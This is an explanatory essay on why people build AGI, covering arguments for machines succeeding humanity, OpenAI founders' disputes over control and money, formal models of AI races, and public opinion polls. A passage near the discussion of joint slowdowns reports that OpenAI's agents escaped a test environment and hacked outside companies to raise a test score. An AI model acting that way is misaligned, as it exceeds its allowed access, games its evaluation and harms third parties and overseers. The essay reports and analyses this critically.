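- It could feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters as much, so evolution had more reason to produce intense pain than intense pleasure. A designer could change this.
- It could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

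Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If getting what you want is all that makes a life go well, that mind is doing extremely well. But few people would give up their own lives to make room for a billion minds that were satisfied with the number of stars. Philosophers who think that preferences matter often exclude unreasonable ones for this reason. A mind that wants friendship and knowledge and gets them doesn't raise this problem, so Shulman and Bostrom can argue for their conclusion in more than one way.

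The argument is powerful if we accept its premises. Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion people, each with a life of value 1, or 100 billion machine minds, each with a life of value 2. The human world then has a total value of 10 billion and the machine world 200 billion, so the machine world is twenty times as good.

| What we assume | Human world | Machine world |
|---|---|---|
| Every life counts, and we add them up | 10 billion | 200 billion |
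| Only feelings count, and the machines have none | 10 billion | 0 |
| Only feelings count, and there is a 5% chance that the machines have them | 10 billion | 10 billion (expected) |
| Every life counts, and we take the average | 1 | 2 |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count, and the machines take over after they die | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count, and the machines cut their lives in half | 8 billion | 4 billion |

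Most of the twentyfold difference comes from the size of the population, because there are ten times as many machines and each life is only twice as good. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the number of lives with how good each life is. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but count the ease of making many digital minds as one way to get super-beneficiaries. The distinction matters because many people would save a hundred lives rather than ten but see no reason to create a hundred happy people rather than ten.

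If only people now alive count, we have no duty to create the machines, and we have a duty not to if they would harm us. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, which most people find hard to accept. A milder version gives people now alive extra weight, but in the example, if the machines cut human lives in half, a person now alive would have to count about fifty times as much as a machine for the human world to be better.

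### Can we tell whether a machine feels anything?

If the machines feel nothing, replacing humanity with them could destroy everything of value on Earth. Someone who cares about achievements might still see some value in a planet of unconscious machines that prove theorems. But many people would find it hard to see what was good about a proof that nobody could enjoy or be puzzled by.

Shiller compares machines to animals. If something behaves as we do because of similar mental processes, we should think that it has similar experiences. This is reasonable for dogs, which don't learn to whimper from human descriptions of pain. It's less convincing for a language model, which could have learned to describe feelings from its training text without having any. Its mental processes might also be quite unlike ours. Shiller says that doubting whether we could ever know is "a very reasonable stance".

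He adds that this doubt doesn't settle the moral question, because a better theory of consciousness might remove it. He is right, but until we have such a theory, the doubt is a good reason not to replace anyone.

Some successionists might reply that a small chance of consciousness is enough when so many lives are at stake. In the example, the machine world has the higher expected value if the machines have more than a 5% chance of being conscious. But this assumes that conscious machines would be happy. If they were just as likely to have lives of value −2, the expected value of the machine world would be zero even if we were sure they were conscious. Replacing humanity by mistake might also be impossible to undo, whereas humanity could spend a century studying consciousness and still create the machines afterwards. Successionists who care about the long run should find this persuasive,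 since Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" reached a similar conclusion about the delay in colonising space.

Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, has done the most to organise people around the idea of replacement. In his podcast's description in *John Smart*, he says he asks AI leaders "what's after man" and how we should define and create a "worthy successor". He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. His two main criteria are that it should be conscious and that it should keep expanding its powers and exploring new possibilities, which he calls "potentia".

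The first criterion answers the worry about unconscious machines, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a machine meets it. The second is not obviously a moral criterion, because a conscious being that kept gaining powers could use them to torture others. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to hold a similar view, describes potentia as something like "the spark of life" and finds Faggella's version rather mystical. The second criterion could still be useful if new powers reliably led to richer experiences, but someone would have to show that they do.

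### Is it a prejudice to prefer people?

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that we don't need to show that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. In his view, we care about humans because we are human, much as people care about their own families. He imagined benevolent aliens who wanted to manage our affairs for the greater good, and thought that a person who weighed this up neutrally would have missed an important question: "Which side are you on?"

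Page could answer that racists have said much the same thing. Shulman and Bostrom also urge caution, because people have used similar ideas to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. Williams thought there was a difference. Racists usually offer further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, which suggests that even they don't think race is enough. But "she's a human being" seems to be a reason to pull someone out of a river without any claim about her abilities.

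Williams's reply is a good one, but it gives us a much clearer reason to refuse to create our replacements than to mistreat machine minds that already exist. A parent may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, but may not injure the stranger's child to help their own. Shulman and Bostrom cite a compatible argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that if super-beneficiaries would have a stronger claim than we do to land and energy, that could be a reason not to make them. We wouldn't be breaking a promise to them or taking their share, because they would never exist.

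In a related objection, the philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects the idea of a cosmic ranking of beings. When someone says a machine would be better than a human, we can ask what it would be better at and who would benefit. The best chess programs play better than any human, but it doesn't follow that the world should have more of them and fewer people.

Shiller could accept this and reply that he is comparing lives, not ranking beings. We often judge one life better than another without needing a cosmic ranking, as when we vaccinate a child so that she won't have polio. But we make these comparisons between humans, who share roughly the same needs and feelings. It's much less clear what it would mean for a machine's life to have a value of 2 and a human's a value of 1.

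Shulman and Bostrom show that the problem is partly mathematical. Economists represent a person's preferences with numbers, called utilities, which they use to predict what the person will choose. If we doubled all those numbers, or added 50 to each, the predictions would stay the same. So we can't use the numbers alone to compare how strongly two beings want something. We need some further standard, and it's hard to say which one is right for beings very unlike us. Without one, the "2" in the calculation above is a guess. Pleasure might serve as the standard, if we could measure it in a machine.

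The argument also has consequences that its supporters may not welcome. Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should eliminate all animal life on Earth, since many wild animals suffer and machines could use the resources better. If engineers later designed minds with lives of value 3, those minds would have to replace the first machines, and so on with every improvement. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure might cause this kind of replacement anyway, as owners erased "obsolete" minds to run newer ones on the same hardware. They suggest that such short lives could be a serious harm.

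### Gradual replacement and displacement

Shiller imagines people having fewer children, or none, and creating machines instead. He doesn't want to force this on anyone or stop anyone from having human children. But if people remained free to have them, humanity probably wouldn't die out. If 99% of people gave up having children and 1% carried on, the next generation would still come from about 80 million people. Everyone in that generation would have parents who wanted human children, so the wish to have them might well spread.

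A gradual replacement could also happen without people agreeing to it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds are cheap to copy, competition could push wages down towards the cost of running one, which might be too little for a person to live on. People would then struggle to pay for food and housing, and might decide they couldn't afford children. The population could fall slowly for a century without any violence, but this would still be displacement, because people would be giving up children they wanted.

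So we need to ask how fast any proposed succession would happen and whether people could refuse it. A slow change gives people more chances to object, but this only helps if they have the power to stop it.

Successionists can reply that nobody gets everyone's permission to change the future. Parents don't ask their neighbours before having a baby, even though the baby may grow up to compete with the neighbours' children for jobs and houses. But a population of machines that could double every few weeks might leave those children with nowhere to live, which one more baby wouldn't do. Governments already restrict choices that seriously harm others, such as a factory owner's decision to pollute a river.

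A third possibility is that humans become the successors themselves. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) More recently he said that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The article presents these statements as conflicting, because people who uploaded their minds to computers would be different enough from us to count as a new species.

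Altman could say that someone who chooses to change hasn't been replaced, and this seems right if the choice is free and the person survives it. But the people who didn't merge with machines would have to live alongside those who did, on whatever terms they could get. The Nation doubts that most people would have the chance to merge. To those who didn't, a merger would look much like being displaced by machines that used to be human.

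### Could people and machines share the world?

If machine minds could have wonderful lives, we might be able to create them without getting rid of ourselves. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should think the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world enormously richer, so most humans might be nearly as happy with the third as with the first.

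The compromise depends on that growth. With today's resources, 0.01% would support only about a million of the 10 billion people in the example. If machines increased the world's resources 10,000-fold, 0.01% would be as much as humanity has now, and with a million-fold increase it would be a hundred times as much.

This seems to be the best answer to the argument for replacement, because it removes most of the reason to choose between humans and machines. Even Shiller says that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for diversity, and in a rich enough world a token share of its resources could support everyone. It is also a sensible hedge, because if the machines turn out to be unconscious, there will still be people whose lives have value.

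Making the arrangement last is harder. If digital minds have equal rights to vote and to a basic income, and can copy themselves at will, they could soon outvote people and use up the welfare budget. But denying them those rights could be a serious injustice. Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking for rules that we would also accept for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit the number of babies or require parents to pay for their upkeep. A similar rule for digital minds wouldn't discriminate against them.

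They also consider designing digital minds that want to protect humans. This might work, but it raises an awkward question about consent. We would be uneasy about parents who edited a child's genes to make it obedient, even if the child grew up to be glad of it. But we have to give a machine some preferences, and it's not obvious why kindness towards humans would be a worse choice than indifference.

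### How many people want machines to replace us?

The Wall Street Journal essay, by David A. Price, calls its subjects "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Futurism, Price had thought of AI leaders as either optimists, who thought AI would be easy to align with human interests, or "doomers", who wanted a time-out. The cheerful apocalyptics were untroubled by the possibility that AI might push humanity aside. Slashdot reports that Price called this "a niche position in the AI world" but said it had influential believers. Shapiro likewise writes of a "growing, but still small" chorus.

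In May 2026, Vox published an account of Faggella's "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York, which staff from AI laboratories attended. When Brad Carson told the audience that AI should remain a tool, Faggella called him "a brave man for entering this room", which suggests that Faggella expected most of them to disagree with Carson. But Carson's presence shows that people didn't have to agree with the idea to attend. Some laboratory staff may have gone because they were curious, or worried about what they would hear.

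Casual remarks are also unreliable evidence of what people believe. Musk took humanity's side against Page, but Shapiro recalls him saying that carbon-based life might just be the bootloader for silicon-based life. Musk may have meant this as a fear, as Altman seems to have done when he used the word "bootloader".

No published survey appears to measure how many AI researchers or developers want machines to replace humanity. The University College London survey covered a different question, whether AGI was inevitable. The closest figure is GCRI's small count of projects with transhumanist goals, but such goals don't necessarily include replacing humanity.

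The number would also depend on the definition. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the usual label leaves out people who want to become the "posthumans" that take over from our species. Torres thinks this wish is widespread in the TESCREAL movements. If so, a survey that asked only about replacement by separate machines would miss most of the people who want an end to humanity as we know it, but one that counted everyone who hoped to upload their mind would include many who would be horrified by Shiller's proposal.

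*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. After only three weeks in San Francisco, she had found this way of thinking common. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports a new name, "handoverism", for the idea that humanity will or should hand control to AI gently and by choice. Teslo's acquaintance was resigned to AI rule and did not seem to want it, so his view is evidence more of a belief about the future than of a motive for building AGI.

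Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes a dispute over how common such views are at Anthropic. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei replied that he did not believe we should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. But the claim he denied was stronger than the one Axios had reported, and his own view doesn't tell us what his employees think. Even if Axios was right, people can want AI to make some decisions without wanting it to control the world or replace humans. Governments, for example, let independent central banks set interest rates but don't hand over all their other powers.

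How companies behave might tell us more about their motives than any of these reports. A company that wanted to fill the world with happy machines would have to find out whether its machines could feel anything, and would worry about making them work all day and then deleting them. A company that treated this as a side issue would probably have another main reason for building AGI. But studying machine welfare wouldn't show that a company wanted such a world, because it might only be trying to avoid cruelty to its machines.

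## How much do rivalry, power and money drive the builders?

Few people say they are building AGI to get rich or powerful. More often, they say that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be them. Private papers from OpenAI's founders, many of them released in a lawsuit, suggest that the founders believed this. The papers also show them fighting over who would be in charge and thinking about how much they would earn.

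### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. OpenAI launched that December. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

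Anthropic gives a similar reason for working on the most advanced models. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving it to others who care less about safety.

This argument assumes that someone will build AGI whatever we do, that the others would handle it worse, and that joining in doesn't add much to the danger. Suppose a company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 21%, and the newcomer should have stayed out.

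Each builder can also argue that the others shouldn't be the ones to win. In February 2016 Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. A year and a half later, two of those colleagues were worried about what Musk himself would do with AGI. Musk later launched xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence. Counting OpenAI, people who came together to stop DeepMind from winning now run at least three competing companies.

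Altman's email was partly a pitch for the support of a rich man who feared AI. Musk's complaints about DeepMind are better evidence of real fear because he was already committed, though he was also urging his colleagues to hire faster. He told them it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sensible in business, but *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) notes that a developer who overestimates a rival may put too much into performance and so increase the risk.

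### Who would be in charge?

In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman had also promised to support regulation, and the laboratory would have started with fewer than a dozen researchers. Still, the plan gave five men from the technology industry the final say over a technology they expected to change the world.

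By 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted to set up a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his share of the influence would quickly fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

On 20 September, Sutskever and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which warned Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same wording.) Musk had said he didn't want such control, but he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and said it would be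 a bad idea to build a company that let Musk become a dictator instead.

They were also unsure of Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too. In the email, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing the company, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations it describes, so we should treat it with caution.

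People who think AGI would be disastrous in the wrong hands have a good reason to want it in their own. This makes a wish to protect the world hard to distinguish from a wish for power, perhaps even for the person who has both. The 2017 dispute gives a little evidence about Musk's motives. If he had only wanted a counterweight to Google, he could have accepted less control and kept the project together. But he may have believed that it would fail without him in charge, as he later said it would.

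### What the founders expected to earn

In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

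In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever similarly admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. They were admitting a fault to the people they were negotiating with, which is strong evidence that money influenced them and shows that they were ashamed of it.

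The company needed money whatever its founders wanted for themselves. In another post about the early emails, OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars of computing power to build AGI. Donations fell far short of that. According to Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017, Musk complained that he had ended up giving 70% of the cash. Founders with no interest in wealth might also have turned to investors, but they could have done so without becoming billionaires.

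The November notes can be read in more than one way. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. But Sutskever had said he could be happy in a non-profit, and Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. OpenAI published these notes at length to show that Musk's lawyers had quoted them selectively. It left out the line about $1 billion, but the filing it was answering had quoted other passages.

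Money mattered for recruits as well. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. He told Musk that the staff were all motivated by the mission, and asked whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Three days earlier, while drafting the announcement that OpenAI would benefit humanity without needing to make a profit, Musk had written that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

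Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had broken its promise to remain a non-profit. He had invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he wanted up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Musk said he would appeal.

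The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers answered a charge of greed by defending the company's new structure as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also accused Musk of suing to slow it down and help xAI.

### How careful teams end up rushing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how rivalry could lead to disaster even if everyone wants to avoid one. Each of n teams has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first and launches its AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

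A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains about ε × s × e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own launch riskier, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

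s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ is 1, which means the largest possible lead in ability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.50. But if one lowers its safety to 0.82, its payoff rises to 0.54 and its rival's falls to 0.34. The rival therefore cuts its safety too. Both end up at a safety level of 0.5, with a payoff of only 0.25 each and a 50% chance of disaster. Both would have been better off with complete safety, but neither had a reason to stick to it alone.

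Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if teams know their own ability, or everyone's. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Teams know their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

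The risk is higher with more teams and more enmity, which is a problem for anyone who joins the race to make it safer. With two moderately hostile teams (e = 0.5) that know nothing about anyone's ability, the risk is zero. Adding a third team just like them raises it to 33%. A newcomer would have to be much more careful than the others to make up for that, which would make it less likely to win.

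The teams are safest when they know least about their own and each other's ability. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead in ability over the second team, divided by e. Two bitter rivals that discover they are almost equal will therefore take almost no precautions. If ability matters twice as much (μ = 2), two bitter rivals have no risk of disaster when they know neither team's ability, a 33% risk when they know only their own, and a 42% risk when they also know their rival's.

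### What the model leaves out

In the model, a team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. Emery and colleagues point out that luck matters in real research, so cutting a few corners doesn't guarantee a win. When they add luck to the model, teams generally take more care. Sharing information about ability can then be safer than keeping it private, because teams that find they are far apart compete less. They also let losing teams cause disasters, which seems realistic, since a company that comes second still has a dangerous system. This change makes the race more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

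The model also has only one decision, whereas real companies can watch one another and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, rivalry doesn't keep them developing forever. They stop, at the latest, when the percentage a firm would add to its profits by developing further while its rival stands still no longer exceeds the percentage risk of disaster. By then, a firm that stops can count on the other to see this and stop too.

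If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. They also race until disaster happens if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop. Knowing more about whether rivals have stopped can therefore make companies safer, even if knowing more about rivals' ability would make them less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would make it harder to tell whether anyone had stopped.

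Removing the competition would slow a company down, but not necessarily enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a monopolist would keep going until the risk to its own profits outweighed the extra money. It would accept a 10% annual risk of disaster if its profits were growing by 20% a year. If the disaster killed everyone, most of the loss would fall on people who had no share in those profits.

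Real people also don't calculate like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on their appetite for risk, but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and how much they feared falling behind. The risk fell only on the participant who took it, and someone who can pass the risk on to everybody else has even less reason to be careful.

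### Is China racing to build AGI?

By July 2017, OpenAI's founders were citing China as a reason to change course. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article headlined "Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030" and wrote that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely. He thought OpenAI should become partly a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at an unknown date, a government project.

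The Chinese plan behind that headline aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That is a goal for AI in general, which a country could reach with excellent factory robots and medical software. China's leaders have spoken about AGI, and some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, say they want to build it. But the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. The public evidence makes it clear that China's government wants to lead in AI, but much less clear that it is racing to build AGI. A secret programme is possible, though it would be hard to hide completely because the largest models need so many chips and so much electricity.

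American officials talk more openly about a race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Dario Amodei has warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI models than American companies do, according to Willison (2026). This fear is reasonable, since a government that already spies on its citizens could spy on them much more with better AI. But it justifies staying ahead of China, not going as fast as possible, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

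People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that America should race whatever China does, because if China races, America has to race to avoid losing, and if China holds back, America can win by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing also brings risks for the racer, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes it more likely that the other side will race. The last point is especially important because the argument for racing treats China's choice as fixed, when China could speed up because America does.

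The atomic bomb project is a warning that such fears can outlast their cause. Emery and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to leave time for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test was over. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

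### Would the companies accept a joint slowdown?

If it is mainly rivalry that keeps AI companies from slowing down, their leaders should be glad to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be "better for the world", but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

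The question became more urgent in July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In 2015 he had doubted that anyone could stop AI. Slowing it is a more modest goal, but he had evidently come to think that people had some control over its speed.

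A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison lists Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Amodei has since argued for a slowdown.

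We would expect all this if rivalry were the main obstacle, but the companies gave up little by saying it. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asks for ways to slow down in case this becomes necessary. A company can endorse that and carry on at full speed. A chief executive who didn't want to slow down could also safely say he would if everyone else did, as long as he thought they never would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that sincerely want to stop would often prefer to stop second.

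A company would be more convincing if it let outsiders check what it was training, because nobody can rely on a pause that they can't verify. It would have to give up some secrecy to do this. We could also learn from how it responded to laws that would bind both it and its rivals. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A developer could have good reasons to oppose that bill, but if it opposed every binding limit, it could hardly keep blaming its competitors.

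OpenAI paused even though its competitors could continue, so rivalry doesn't override everything else. But a company whose software has just broken into other companies also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation, and it may need to find out what went wrong before it can safely continue. We therefore can't tell from this pause whether OpenAI would stop before an accident.

Some employees have gone further than their leaders. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In a related post Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Both seem to think the danger is serious, but Hubinger has not said he will leave. Someone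 can decide to stay in good conscience if they think the work will go on without them and that their replacement would be less careful. The argument for founding OpenAI was similar, and a large salary and valuable shares make it easier for an employee to believe.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think AI executives talk about danger and inevitability because it is good for business. If a product might take over the world, investors may conclude that it is very valuable. Rules written in response to the warnings may be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. And if AGI is inevitable, nobody can blame the people who build it. Quartz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI partly as "a positioning statement". Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes the familiar accusation that Amodei is protecting his market position or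 trying to slow down his competitors. She doesn't believe it, and thinks he feels obliged to describe what is coming.

Developers can reply that the warnings are poor marketing, because they frighten customers and voters and encourage politicians to propose bans. The private emails are also evidence that the fears aren't only marketing, since Musk and his colleagues were worrying about an AGI dictatorship years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Coxon had even less to gain, since he gave up his job.

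But the emails also show that people can believe something and still adjust what they tell the public about it. In January 2016, when OpenAI was promoting itself as an open organisation, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

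Someone can also sincerely warn about AGI and still want to control it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that even if the companies learn to control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". A warning against other people's AGI is therefore weak evidence that the speaker doesn't want power, though it is stronger if the speaker also supports limits on their own company.

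The claim that AGI is inevitable deserves more suspicion than the claim that it is dangerous. Warning of a danger doesn't increase it, but calling AGI inevitable can help bring it about, because engineers and investors who believe the claim will want to join the companies that seem likely to win. Altman wrote in 2015 that AI was going to happen anyway, then raised money and hired some of the world's best researchers to build it.

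## Does the public want AGI, and for what?

Most Americans hope AI will help cure diseases, but very few want companies to build AGI as fast as they can. People who cite polls on this often mix up three questions: whether the public likes today's AI tools, what it hopes AI will do, and whether it wants anyone to build AGI or superintelligence. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot and hopes AI will help cure cancer may still oppose building superintelligence.

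### Using AI without liking it

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Three in ten said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said they hurt it. But four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one.

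Young adults use AI more than older people do, but they are more pessimistic about it. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. They may have more to lose, since many are just starting their careers.

People who use AI a lot like it better than people who don't use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country and 9% expected a positive one, while heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. We can't tell from this whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already liked the idea of AI use it more.

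### What people hope AI will do

The largest study of what people want from AI covers only people who already use it. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* ranks their answers to the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories.

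| What Claude users most wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| To do better, more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising their lives | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solutions to society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| To start or expand a business | 8.7% |
| To learn | 8.4% |
| To make art, games or other creative work | 5.6% |

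The public emphasizes health much more. Anthropic (2026) also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whether or not they used AI, in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Nearly half (48%) chose curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Making technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness came last.

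Some of the difference comes from the questions. Anthropic asked its users what AI would do "for you", which invites personal answers about things like email or school fees, and recorded only one wish per person. The public had three choices, so they could tick cancer and still have two left for themselves. Active users have also usually found something a product does for them, so their wishes may lean towards what chatbots already do well. But a third survey, by Annenberg, supports the public's emphasis on health. Annenberg asked Americans about AI's effects in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%).

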